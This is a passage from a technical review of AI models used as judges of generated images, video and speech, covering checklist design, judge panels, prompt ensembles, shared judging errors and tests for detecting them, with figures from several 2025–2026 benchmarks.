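Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MDMR-Bench*, had Gemini 3 Pro write the checklists for a test of image generators that combine elements from several pictures. Their instructions are a good starting point for any checklist. Each question should cover one thing that a judge can see in the picture, avoid matters of taste, and earn credit for a "yes". For "three red cups on a blue table", with the fourth cup mostly hidden, three judges might answer:

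| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there at least one cup? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are there exactly three cups? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is every cup red? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a table? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the table blue? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is every cup on the table? | Yes | Yes | Can't tell |
| Score | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |

Judge C can't answer the last question because the base of the fourth cup is out of sight, so the question doesn't count towards its score. A majority vote on each question still wrongly passes the picture. But the checklist shows that the judges disagree about the number of cups, so the developer knows what to check.

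The developer can then ask each judge to draw a box around every cup. Judges A and B draw three boxes and judge C draws four. The developer crops the area inside the extra box from the original file and asks all three judges whether it contains a cup. If at least two say yes, the picture scores 5 of 6, or fails if every one of the six answers must be yes. This check works only because judge C noticed the extra cup.

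Questions that depend on one another can distort the score. A picture of three red cups with no table fails the last three questions and scores 3 of 6, although it has only one fault. Skipping the two questions that assume a table changes the score to 3 of 4. Adding "Is the picture free of objects that the prompt didn't ask for?" would cause a similar problem, because a picture with a fourth cup would then lose two points for it.

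To check their judges, Zheng and colleagues asked five people to answer checklist questions about 800 generated pictures, which gave 5,924 majority decisions. The judges compared with them as follows:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.3% | 0.642 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 0.618 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 84.9% | 0.617 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.0% | 0.472 |

Judging by Gemini's two figures, chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. The people agreed with one another much more closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters) of 0.88. So even on short yes-or-no questions, the judges were clearly less reliable than people.

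The four models agreed with one another more on most of the five aspects tested when they used the checklist than when they gave scores. Five auditors checked 2,962 of the checklist's questions and found only 37 that were incorrect, ambiguous or unanswerable. The audit didn't look for missing questions, though, and a judge that follows a checklist can overlook any fault the checklist doesn't mention.

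Zheng and colleagues graded the generators with Gemini and then repeated the grading with GPT-5.4. The top three stayed in the same order, while the next three changed places. Scores fell by an average of 2.4 points for OpenAI's two generators and 3.4 points for Google's two. A grader's preference for generators from its own company would produce a difference in this direction, but one point is small compared with most of the gaps between the generators.

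### Making the judge locate its evidence

*GenOlympiad* uses a more thorough version of the box-drawing step. Its prompts include a request for 23 dice that add up to 131 and one for a compass whose needle points at the setting sun. For questions that need it, Hu and colleagues have the judge mark its evidence on the picture before anything is graded:

1. A program written for the prompt specifies what to mark. For the dice, it asks for a box around each one. For the compass, it asks for a line extending the needle and an outline of the sun.
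2. A vision-language model makes the marks.
3. The model checks them by answering simple questions, such as whether the line really lies along the needle. If a mark is wrong, the model tries again, up to a fixed limit.
4. An ordinary program counts the boxes, adds up the dice or checks whether the line crosses the sun.

The model never has to count or add. On 117 questions of this kind, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer as most people on 80 (68.4%) when asked directly and on 107 (91.5%) with the marks. This gain is much larger than any panel in the previous sections achieved over its best member.

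The marking fails if objects are tiny, overlap heavily or nearly match the background. Hu and colleagues then leave the task out of the generator's score instead of guessing. This is sensible for a single picture but can skew a ranking. Generators with lower scores tended to have more failures (a rank correlation of −0.92), so their scores left out more tasks. If the omitted pictures were mostly bad, the weak generators' scores are too high.

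The method is also expensive. Evaluating a picture takes an average of 59.5 model readings, so a panel of three would need nearly 180. The extra judges might add little, because when Hu and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-5.6 or GPT-4.1, each gave the same answer as Gemini on 96.7% of the 365 questions in their human study. A majority of the three could therefore overrule Gemini on at most 3.3% of those questions. For counts and positions, it makes sense to spend money on locating the evidence before adding judges.

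### Why overall rankings agree less

Agreement looks much lower when judges rank pictures by overall quality. In *PixelBench*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had twelve models draw pixel art (pictures made of visible square pixels) for 100 tasks. Ten people with art backgrounds ranked the twelve pictures for each task. GPT-6 Astra scored each picture separately from 0 to 100, and Hong and colleagues compared the order of its scores with the people's average ranking.

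They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. They started with a simple prompt and added one change at a time:

| Protocol | All tasks | New pictures | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score only | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| Margin added to the picture | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.536 |
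| Criteria for each type of task added | 0.544 | 0.553 | 0.517 |
| Reference picture added | 0.557 | 0.563 | 0.538 |

The margin, a transparent strip along the top and left, was meant to help the vision encoder. Enlarging a 16-pixel-wide drawing to 512 pixels turns each original pixel into a block 32 pixels wide, so one of the encoder's patches can fall entirely inside a single colour. The margin shifts the blocks relative to the patches.

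These gains are all small, and each overall figure is uncertain by about 0.04 either way. The criteria seem to have helped with new pictures but not with edits. Eight of the ten people had also seen the reference pictures, which may have brought their rankings closer to the judge's. The choice of judge mattered more than the prompt. With the final protocol, tau was 0.058 lower for Claude Opus 5 and 0.144 lower for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash than for GPT-6 Astra, although the three ran with different amounts of reasoning.

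A tau of 0.557 means that the judge put about 51 of the 66 possible pairs of the twelve pictures in the same order as the people did. Two individual raters agreed less on average, with a tau of 0.459, or about 48 pairs. Hong and colleagues also compared each rater with the average ranking of the other nine. The raters scored between 0.465 and 0.649 on this test, and the judge scored 0.554, higher than three of them.

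So the difference between 85% agreement on a checklist and a tau of 0.557 comes partly from the measures and partly from the task. "Is the table blue?" has an answer that most people accept, while an overall ranking requires deciding how much a clumsy outline matters compared with a dull palette. A ranking also requires choosing between pictures that are almost equally good. The judge's tau was 0.472 on the smallest canvases, where a single pixel can change a shape and the raters often disagreed, and 0.697 on the largest, where good and bad work differed more.

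Averaging over many tasks removes much of this noise. Across all 100 tasks, the judge's ranking of the twelve models had a correlation of 0.958 with the people's. GPT-6 Astra ranked its own drawings first, but nine of the ten people and both of the other judges also ranked them first. A judge can therefore be good enough to compare generators even if it is poor at picking the better of two particular pictures.

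Even narrow questions can be hard. In *VisionQ* (2026), judges chose which of several outputs from computer-vision programs best met one stated criterion. The best judge agreed with the experts on 68.6% of 309 questions, compared with 32.2% for guessing. A narrow question helps most when the answer is plainly visible, but many of these comparisons depended on fine detail.

### One model under several prompts

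A developer can also form a panel from a single model by asking it the same question in different words. Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, did this with GPT-4o, which had to say which of two generated pictures people would prefer. Some of the prompts gave it a role, such as landscape artist or graphic designer. Because one prompt may suit photographs and another abstract art, their method gives the prompts different weights for different kinds of picture:

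1. Write several prompts that ask the same question.
2. Collect unlabelled pictures from the generator and have a program sort them into groups that look alike.
3. Take a few pairs for which people's preferences are known. Ask the judge about each pair with every prompt, and record the probability it gives to the picture that people chose.
4. For each group, find the prompt weights that give people's choices the highest probability. A labelled pair counts more towards the groups it resembles. A penalty keeps the weights nearly equal unless the labels clearly favour some prompts.
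5. For a new pair, average the judge's probabilities using those weights.

If p(z|x) is how strongly the new pair x belongs to group z, and w(z,a) is the weight of prompt a in that group, the probability of verdict y is

P(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) × Σ_a w(z,a) × P(y|x,a)

Slyman and colleagues tested the method on 14,400 pairs. They measured its accuracy and its calibration, which is how well the judge's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated judge is right on about 90% of the verdicts to which it gives a probability of 90%. The calibration error is the average gap between the two. With ten prompts and twenty labelled pairs, the results were:

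| Method | Accuracy | Kappa | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt chosen at random | 66.7% | 0.315 | 0.260 |
| Best prompt on the labelled pairs | 81.2% | 0.610 | 0.127 |
| Plain average of ten prompts | 80.4% | 0.600 | 0.142 |
| Weighted, same weights for all pictures | 81.0% | 0.602 | 0.114 |
| Weighted by kind of picture | 82.0% | 0.627 | 0.091 |

A plain average achieves most of the gain in accuracy over a random prompt, and it needs no labels. Weighting by kind of picture adds 1.6 points and cuts calibration error by about a third, which is useful if the developer wants to send only the doubtful pairs to a person.

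The evidence that the method works by matching prompts to pictures is weaker. Accuracy was almost the same with 4 groups as with 64, and twenty labelled pairs provide very little information about 64 groups. Some of the improvement may come from the penalty, which keeps the weights from following a few labels too closely. Slyman and colleagues found sensible matches, such as the landscape artist prompt for drawings of fields, but in a version with 200 labelled pairs.

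Rewording the prompt can't restore a detail that the vision encoder lost. If GPT-4o can't see the fourth cup, it will probably also miss the cup when prompted to answer as a landscape artist. In the product-description study from the previous section, one model's errors under different prompts were much more correlated than the errors of different models. Using several prompts also can't remove a preference that the model has under all of them.

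The judge also remained overconfident. Slyman and colleagues showed it pairs of pictures in which people of different backgrounds matched the same caption. It had no good reason to prefer either picture, so its confidence should ideally have been 50%. With ten prompts and twenty labelled pairs, its mean confidence was 84% for a random prompt, 70% for the full method and 66% for the plain average. A prompt panel is an inexpensive way to reduce the effects of wording, and a developer can use one for each model in a mixed panel.

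### Generated video

A video can be wrong even if every frame looks right. Suppose the prompt is "a hand puts a third red cup on a blue table". The third cup might slide into place before the hand touches it, or one of the first two cups might vanish behind the hand and not reappear. A checklist for this video needs questions about the beginning, middle and end, such as "Are there two cups at the start?", "Does the hand hold the third cup until it is on the table?" and "Do the first two cups stay in place throughout?"

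*Sci-VBench* (2026), a test of scientific videos, gives the judge this sort of information in advance. The prompt includes a guide to the stages the video should show. It asks about one criterion at a time, defines each score from 1 to 5, and asks for a short justification before the score.

Many judges receive a video as a series of still frames, and a brief fault can fall between them. If a judge receives one frame per second of an eight-second video, a cup that disappears for 0.4 seconds has about a 40% chance of being missing from one of the eight frames. At eight frames per second, the cup would be missing from at least three, but the judge would have to process 64 frames. *KeyFrame-Compass* (2026) tried eight, four and two frames per second on the same videos and found that the scores hardly changed. This could mean that most of the faults lasted long enough to appear at any of these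 rates, or that the judge made little use of the extra frames. A developer can find out by adding a brief fault to a good video and checking whether the judge detects it.

*RAVEN-Eval* (Jia, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare videos in pairs. Each judge receives eight frames from each video, the prompt and a list of requirements written for the task. It judges every pair twice, with the order of the videos reversed the second time, and may declare a tie. A judge's verdict counts in full if it is the same both times. Otherwise, the judge gives half a vote to each video, and the pair's weight is reduced to two-thirds of normal if one of the three judges is inconsistent and to zero if all three are.

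A statistical model then turns the verdicts into a strength θ for each video generator. The probability that generator i beats generator j is

P(i beats j) = θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j + η√(θ_iθ_j))

where η sets how common ties are. If two generators are equally strong and η is 1, each wins a third of the time and they tie in the remaining third. Allowing ties doesn't mean that judges will use them enough, since the vision-language models in *Whose Values Are Generated?* declared far fewer than people did. Ties are also a normal part of human judgment of video. Five experts who compared the same videos for Jia and colleagues, with ties allowed, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.714, so even experts leave some room for disagreement.

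*RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of video judges. It uses 800 generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects. People rated each video from 1 to 5 on how physically believable it was and how well it carried out the instruction. The two ratings can differ a lot. One video of a robot packing an object scored 4 for physics and 2 for the instruction, because the robot moved believably but didn't finish the job.

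Of the 29 existing judges tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best proprietary model, and its overall correlation with people's ratings was 0.63. GPT-5.5's correlation on physical believability was only 0.49. Judges built for video did no better, reaching at most 0.42 on physics and 0.59 on instructions. Some mistakes were obvious. GPT-5.5 missed duplicated stickers and extra hands. Another judge gave credit for opening a refrigerator whose door stayed shut, and another reported that a bottle was on its target when it had landed beside it.

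Training on human-checked examples helped much more than using a bigger model. Ma and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on about 12,000 videos, and its overall correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.72. After training, its correlation was 0.78 on instructions but only 0.65 on physics. The same group of annotators labelled the training and test videos, so the model may partly have learned their habits. But it also improved on two outside tests of physical realism, so it probably learned something more general too.

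Like picture judges, video judges agree more when the question is specific. In *Code2Video-Compass* (2026), where models write code that draws a video, three judges scored 200 videos. The correlations between pairs of judges were 0.81 to 0.89 on whether the video followed the instructions, and 0.73 to 0.82 on overall quality. These figures measure how well the judges agreed with one another, not with people.

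*Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026) fits the criteria to each judge model separately. The judge scores a set of videos on an initial list of criteria for physical realism, and a simple statistical model learns to predict people's ratings from those scores. A language model then uses the prediction errors to drop, merge, split, redefine or add criteria, and the judge scores the videos again. A panel built this way can't vote criterion by criterion, because its members answer different questions. It would have to combine their final ratings, after checking each judge on human-rated videos that weren't used to choose its criteria.

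## Errors that image judges share

When three judges all miss the fourth cup in an image, their verdicts match, and the panel looks as reliable as it does on an easy image. Someone can find the mistake only by comparing the verdicts with those of people or of a program that works differently. Several studies from 2026 made such comparisons for images, and in some of them, close agreement between judges was a poor guide to whether they were right.

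### Agreement on the wrong threshold

*Whose Values Are Generated?* examines which cultural values a generated picture expresses when the prompt leaves them open. For "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom", one generator might draw a teacher lecturing to raised hands, and another a teacher leaning in to listen to a student. The researchers count the listening teacher as evidence of equality rather than hierarchy, one of six pairs of opposing values. Their panel of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 grades each picture in four steps:

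1. Each model lists visible evidence for any of the twelve values and explains how it supports that value.
2. A program pools the three lists, merges identical items and removes the names of the models that proposed them.
3. Each model describes the picture afresh. It then checks whether each item on the pooled list is really in the picture and really supports the value, and it can add evidence that the list lacks.
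4. The models vote. A model supports a value if it accepts at least one piece of evidence for it, and the panel needs two of the three.

In the first human check, nine people reviewed the evidence for 60 pictures, with three reviewers per picture. The panel agreed with the majority of reviewers on 84.2% of 720 verdicts about whether a picture expressed a value (kappa 0.65). The reviewers agreed with one another to a similar degree (Krippendorff's alpha 0.62), so the panel did about as well as could be expected. It mostly erred by missing values. It missed 99 of the 286 values that reviewers found, while reviewers agreed with 187 of the 202 it found. Agreement was probably higher because the reviewers worked mostly from the models' own list of evidence, to which they added only 17 items.

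In the second check, described in the first section, people and the judges decided which of two pictures expressed a value more strongly. Each of the 60 pairs came from one prompt and two generators, and a judge's answer counted only if swapping the order of the pictures didn't change it. The judges agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.55, but their majority agreed with the human majority at only 0.15. People rated the two pictures about the same in half of the pairs, while the judges did so in only 5.

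Because of that difference, the two majorities could have agreed on at most 35 of the 60 pairs, made up of the 30 where people chose a picture and the judges' five ties. That would give a kappa of about 0.43 if left and right were equally common answers. They actually agreed on 23. Both chose the same picture in 22 of those and tied in the other, so the judges matched only one of the people's 30 ties. The judges' other four ties fell on pairs where people had a favourite, which leaves at most four pairs where the judges and the people favoured opposite pictures. The judges seem to have detected much the same differences as people did, but to have chosen a picture even when the difference was very small.

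A developer who uses a panel in place of viewers wants to know what viewers would notice. If the judges share a slight preference that viewers don't, comparing more pairs will make the winning generator's lead look more certain without correcting for that preference. Perhaps the judges were right here and the people didn't look carefully for small differences. The people agreed with one another at only 0.30, and 60 pairs is a small sample.

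Voting made the result worse because Muse and Luna, whose kappas with the human majority were only 0.14 and 0.12, could outvote Gemini, which reached 0.30. But when each model did the whole job of finding evidence for a value by itself, Gemini came last with 0.42, behind Muse (0.68) and Luna (0.60), so a developer can't assume that the best judge for one question is also the best for another. The researchers concluded that their panel can't yet measure how strongly a picture expresses a value, and they report only whether it does.

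### Visible defects

A judge can also be reliable on one criterion and too lenient on another. For *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) had three people score pictures from 14 generators on four criteria, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the same pictures. The table gives the rank correlation of each person's scores, and of the judge's, with the average of two people's scores. The bias is the judge's average score minus the people's, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

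| Criterion | Between people | Judge and people | Judge's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Coherence of the content | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Freedom from defects | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.06 |
| Overall | 0.68 | 0.72 | −0.02 |

The judge predicted people's relevance scores as well as another person would have. Defects were the only criterion on which it both did worse than a person and scored too generously. It took too little off for unreadable text, glitches at the edges of objects and misaligned layouts. Its bias of 0.06 is about a quarter of a point on the original scale of 1 to 5, but that is an average over all the pictures, including those without defects, so the error is probably larger on a picture with garbled lettering. The overall score doesn't show this leniency, because the judge's harshness on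 the other criteria more than cancels it.

The judge also agreed less with people when grading images from the best generator. For images made from text prompts alone, its rank correlation with people was 0.81 for Infinity, one of the weaker generators, and 0.39 for GPT-Image-1, the strongest. People also agreed less with each other about GPT-Image-1's images, and the scores for those images varied much less, which by itself lowers a correlation. Still, a judge that passes a test on a weak generator's obvious failures may do much worse on a strong generator's small ones.

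*ImagenWorld* used one judge, so it can't show whether other judges miss the same defects. A study of pictures that a model had already selected found evidence that they do.

### Pictures that a similar model selected

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares two ways of getting more correct pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The first trains the generator further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct pictures. The second leaves the generator unchanged, draws 16 pictures for each prompt and has a vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B, pick the best.

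Two automatic judges, a vision-language model (Qwen3-VL-8B) and a detector, graded the results. The detector is a program that finds the objects in a picture and applies fixed rules about their number, colour and position. People labelled the same 796 pictures, two pictures for each of 398 prompts. Two people both labelled 100 of the pictures and agreed on 98, so there was little doubt about the right answers.

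| Judged by | Picked pictures correct | Trained generator's correct | Wrong picks passed | Wrong pictures from trained generator passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL | 77.1% | 76.6% | 34.7% | 18.8% |
| Detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| Both must pass it | 58.0% | 68.1% | 11.0% | 7.3% |

Qwen3-VL passed 95% of the correct pictures, both the picked ones and those from the trained generator. But it also passed 41 of the 118 wrong picked pictures (35%), compared with 18 of the 96 wrong pictures from the trained generator (19%). As a result, its grades showed no gap between the two sources, while people judged the picked pictures correct 5.5 percentage points less often.

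Selecting one picture from several can make a judge wrong more often when the model that picks the picture shares the judge's weakness. Suppose a generator is asked for three red cups and draws 16 pictures, all with four. The extra cup is obvious in 14 of them and almost hidden in the other 2. A judge that misses almost hidden cups would wrongly pass a randomly chosen picture one time in eight. A picker with the same weakness would find three cups only in those two pictures, so it would always pick one of them, and the judge would always pass it.

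The picker and the judge belong to different model families, but both contain a Qwen3 language model. That might have explained the overlap, so Bhatnagar tried two more vision-language judges, one from another family and one four times as large. Both also passed the wrong picks. This could happen wherever a developer uses one vision-language model to filter pictures, for a product or for training data, and a panel of others to check what remains. To detect it, people need to label pictures that got through the filter, because labels on a random sample of unfiltered pictures won't reveal it.

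The detector made the opposite mistake. It scored the picked pictures 10.8 points below the trained generator's, about twice the gap people saw. It recognised 89.7% of the trained generator's correct pictures but only 78.9% of the correct picked ones, and most of that difference came from prompts about colours. The detector uses the same colour classifier as the program that rewarded the generator during training, although replacing the classifier didn't remove the problem. A judge can therefore share errors with the program used to train a generator, as well as with other judges.

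Requiring both the detector and the language model to pass a picture reduced the number of wrong picks accepted from 41 to 13, but it also rejected 22% of the correct ones. If the two judges had erred independently on the wrong picks, they would have accepted only about 6. So even a detector and a language model make some of the same errors, though their errors overlap much less than those of two vision-language models seem to.

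### Judging without looking

A judge almost always receives the prompt and the questions along with the picture, and perhaps an answer to grade. It can often guess a plausible verdict from this text alone. Most generators draw a blue table when asked for one, so a judge that always answers yes to "Is the table blue?" will usually be right.

The clearest evidence that image judges share errors comes from models that grade text about pictures. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two answers to a question about a picture was better, first with the picture and then without it. On one test, GPT-4o matched people's choices 66.5% of the time with the picture and 65.5% without it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash matched them 66.9% and 64.9% of the time. LLaVA-1.6 did slightly better without the picture. On a second test, including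 the picture raised agreement with people by 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points.

The judges instead favored answers that seemed to contain more information. One example pairs a question about a park's name with a picture of a bench that has no name on it. The judge prefers an answer with an invented name, supposedly carved on the bench, to the correct answer that the name isn't visible. Yet when the same model answers the question itself, it correctly replies that the picture doesn't give the name. GPT-4o was right 85.3% of the time when the better answer was also the more informative one, and 26.3% of the time when it wasn't. Cases of the second kind made up only 32% of the test, so the overall score looked respectable.

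Making answers similar in length reduced this bias, but much of it remained. Zou and colleagues had more success with a method in which the judge corrects both answers against the picture, merges them into one accurate answer, and compares the originals with the result. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.8%. In a test on another model, it roughly doubled the time per verdict. When GPT-4o wrote its own answer first, without seeing the other two, accuracy fell slightly because it marked down correct details that its answer had left out.

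Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 judges that scored single answers from 1 to 10. They replaced the picture with a black rectangle, or with a picture from an unrelated item, and measured how far the score fell as a share of how far it could fall. If y is the original score and ŷ the new one, that share is

(y − ŷ) / (y − 1)

with any rise counted as zero. A fall from 9 to 5 gives 4/8, or 0.5. The averages for some of the judges were:

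| Judge | Black picture | Unrelated picture | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Nearly every judge marked an answer down when it didn't fit the question, but far fewer did so when it didn't fit the picture. GPT-5.1 took off only a fifth of the available points even when it received a black picture and no question. A panel of o3, GPT-5.1 and LLaVA-Critic would probably agree quite well about a picture that none of them had received. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro's results suggest that the weakness isn't inevitable. Size and special training aren't enough to prevent it, since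 LLaVA-Critic is a large model built for judging.

Letting judges answer that they couldn't tell helped only partly. Three judges that Lee and colleagues tested used this option on 7 to 26% of items but were still too generous on many of the rest. Telling the judges to inspect the question, the picture and the answer in turn before scoring improved two of the three and made little difference to LLaVA-Critic-7B.

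Neither study graded generated pictures. For those, the risk is greater with a single score or a checklist, where the prompt reveals the desired answer, than with a pairwise comparison, where both pictures come from the same prompt and the text gives the judge no reason to prefer either. "How many cups are there?" is a safer question than "Are there exactly three cups?", provided the judge hasn't seen the prompt.

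### Tests for shared errors

None of these tests needs access to the inside of a model, and most need few human labels.

| Test | What a good judge does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the picture | Declines to grade it or fails it | The verdict comes from the text |
| Swap in another picture | Fails whatever no longer fits | The judge doesn't check the picture against the prompt |
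| Plant a defect | Lowers the grade and names the defect | The judge can't see that kind of defect, or doesn't penalise it |
| Show pairs that people call equal | Usually declares a tie | The judge treats trivial differences as decisive |
| Add a detector | Agrees with it on counts and positions | One of the two is wrong, and a person should look |

For the no-image run, the developer should remove the whole picture. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), two models lost only about 3% of their accuracy on questions about which objects were in a picture after the researchers deleted a random 75% of the image data. That could mean that the models rely on the text, or that a quarter of a picture is enough to recognise a large object. Counting how many verdicts change also helps, because comparing accuracy alone can hide a judge's use of the picture. If a judge corrects ten verdicts when it gets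 the picture but gets nine others wrong that it had right without it, its total rises by only one.

A swapped picture is most informative when it is nearly right. A judge that rejects a photograph of a dog may still accept two red cups on a blue table when the prompt asked for three, so the swaps should include pictures made from similar prompts. If another model reads the judges' explanations to see whether they noticed the swap, its instructions have to cover swapped pictures as well as missing ones. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-4o mini classified replies without seeing the pictures, using instructions written for missing pictures. Among the replies that acknowledged the problem, according to a judge with access to the pictures, it wrongly classed 24% as unaware when the picture was blank and 68% when it was unrelated.

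Planted defects test whether the judge sees the particular fault that matters, which a blank picture can't test. *Whose Values Are Generated?* added to each prompt a visible detail that expressed a known value, generated 488 pictures, and showed the panel only the original, neutral prompt with each picture. Depending on the pair of values, the panel found the planted one in 56 to 90% of pictures, compared with 17 to 51% of pictures made without the detail. Some misses were the generators' fault, such as when two generators were asked for a nervous speaker reading from a script and drew a calm one. Others were the judges' fault. For example, the panel recognised the value in only one of two pictures that both showed a teacher filling in a rigid timetable with a ruler.

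Editing a defect into a finished picture avoids the first problem, since a person can confirm that the defect is there. A developer might paste a partly hidden fourth cup into 100 pictures that people have approved. If each of three judges misses 20 of the extra cups and their errors are independent, all three should miss the same cup about once. If all three miss the same 12, they share a blind spot, and adding another judge of the same kind is unlikely to remove it. The test should also include the unedited pictures, because otherwise a judge that reports an extra cup in every picture would get a perfect score.

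To build the test with equal pairs, the developer asks several people to compare pictures made from the same prompt and keeps the pairs that most of them call about the same. Showing a judge the same picture twice is a simpler first check that needs no labels, but it is much easier to pass. If the judges nearly always choose a winner, the developer can ask them for a probability instead and count anything close to 50% as a tie, using pairs that people have labelled to set the cut-off. Looking at the winners may also show what the judges are responding to, such as brighter colours or more detail.

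A detector is useful only for questions it can answer reliably. Bhatnagar tuned the detector's thresholds on 240 labelled pictures and then had people count objects in others. The detector and Qwen3-VL each counted correctly in 47 of 50 pictures when the prompt asked for five objects, but neither was reliable at six or seven, so the study left those counts out. A detector also can't tell whether a hand looks natural or a teacher looks attentive. If the detector were just one more vote, three vision-language models that all miss the same cup would outvote it, so it is better to send a picture to a person whenever the detector and the panel disagree about something the detector is good at.

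## Grading speech, music and other sound

A transcript leaves out qualities of speech that a grader may need to judge, and music may have no words to transcribe. Suppose a traveller, close to tears, tells a voice assistant that the airline has cancelled a flight, and the assistant replies, "I'm sorry about that. The next flight leaves at nine tomorrow." A grader who reads the transcript can check the time, but can't tell whether the voice sounds sympathetic or cheerful, whether it has the accent the user asked for, how long the assistant took to answer, or whether a hiss almost covers the word "nine".

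These differences matter most when the generators are good. *REAL* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026) collected 207 pairs of synthetic Chinese speech clips from four strong systems. Both clips in a pair had the same text, and at least seven of ten listeners preferred the same one. A speech recogniser got only 1.27% of the characters wrong, so the two transcripts would usually be almost identical. The listeners were reacting to things like misplaced pauses and flat delivery.

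An audio-language model can process the recording itself, through an encoder much like the one for pictures, so anything audible could in principle affect the grade. A text model can read a transcript, perhaps with measurements such as pitch and loudness, but its grade can't reflect features that neither the transcript nor the measurements capture. A developer can also train a judge on people's preferences, which usually gives it one narrow skill, such as recognising natural speech.

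A text model is often enough when only the words matter. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), six text models graded spoken-dialogue systems' replies against written criteria, and their agreement with people ranged from a kappa of 0.77 to 0.87. But transcripts can hide faults. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), Gemini read transcripts to find clips in which a speech model had started producing gibberish. It agreed with the majority of eight listeners on 36 of 40 clips. In the other four, most listeners heard gibberish that Gemini missed, perhaps because garbled sounds had been transcribed as plausible words.

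### Asking a model to listen

*Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how best to question an audio-language model. Its method, AudioJudge, asks the model to compare two recordings. GPT-4o-Audio did this in six tasks of about 200 pairs each. In three of them, it decided whether two pronunciations of a word matched, which clip was faster, and whether two clips had the same speaker. In the other three, it decided which clip sounded better.

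The researchers sent the two clips either as separate files or joined into one recording with a short signal between them. They also tried adding transcripts and solved examples. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Set-up | Pronunciation | Speed | Same speaker | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clips | 46.0% | 46.9% | 61.5% | 60.2% |
| With correct transcripts | 63.0% | 39.1% | 51.8% | 59.1% |
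| With four separate examples | 46.5% | 53.6% | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| Joined clips | 66.0% | 54.2% | 64.0% | 65.4% |
| Joined clips and four joined examples | 66.5% | 55.3% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| People | 69.5% | 77.8% | 83.0% | 76.2% |

Joining the clips gave most of the improvement. Transcripts helped with pronunciation but made the judge worse at comparing speeds and speakers. Even with the best set-up, the judge could barely tell which clip was faster. The correct answers for that task came from dividing the number of phonemes (speech sounds) by each clip's duration, so a developer who needs the speaking rate is better off calculating it than asking a judge.

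Manakul and colleagues also built a panel to grade whole replies. Their test, SpeakBench, has 82 spoken instructions that ask for both content and a way of speaking, such as reciting the alphabet like a film-trailer narrator. People made 508 comparisons between replies from 13 systems. The panel runs the same model under three prompts, which tell it to judge only the words, only the manner of speaking or only the sound quality. Each prompt produces a winner or a tie, and the majority decides. The rank correlations with people's ordering of the 13 systems were:

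| Judge | One prompt | One prompt with examples | Three prompts | Three prompts with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.731 | 0.775 | 0.802 | 0.846 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.846 | 0.857 | 0.912 | 0.857 |

The panel did better than the single prompt with both models, but the comparison covered only 13 systems. Moving one system by four or five places could account for Gemini's rise from 0.846 to 0.912. The examples improved GPT-4o-Audio's panel but made Gemini's worse.

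This panel is one model in three roles, so it can't catch a fault that the model doesn't detect under any of the prompts. Its members also answer different questions, which makes a majority vote risky. If one reply gives the right flight time and the other gives the wrong time but has a nicer voice and a cleaner recording, the wrong reply wins by two votes to one.

Clip order affected the models' verdicts less when they were judging only the words. On spoken versions of chatbot replies, GPT-4o-Audio gave the same verdict after the clips swapped places on 89.8% of pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 87.4%. When asked which clip was faster, GPT-4o-Audio picked whichever came second in 49.2% of pairs. Order also had more effect when the two clips were close in quality.

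When people rated two replies as equal, all the models tested for length bias preferred the longer one. Ties made up only about a fifth of the comparisons, and the bias didn't favour particular systems, so GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of the systems still had a correlation above 0.9 with people's. Adding noise almost as loud as the speech left most of its verdicts unchanged, which is useful for judging what was said but would be a fault if the model were judging sound quality.

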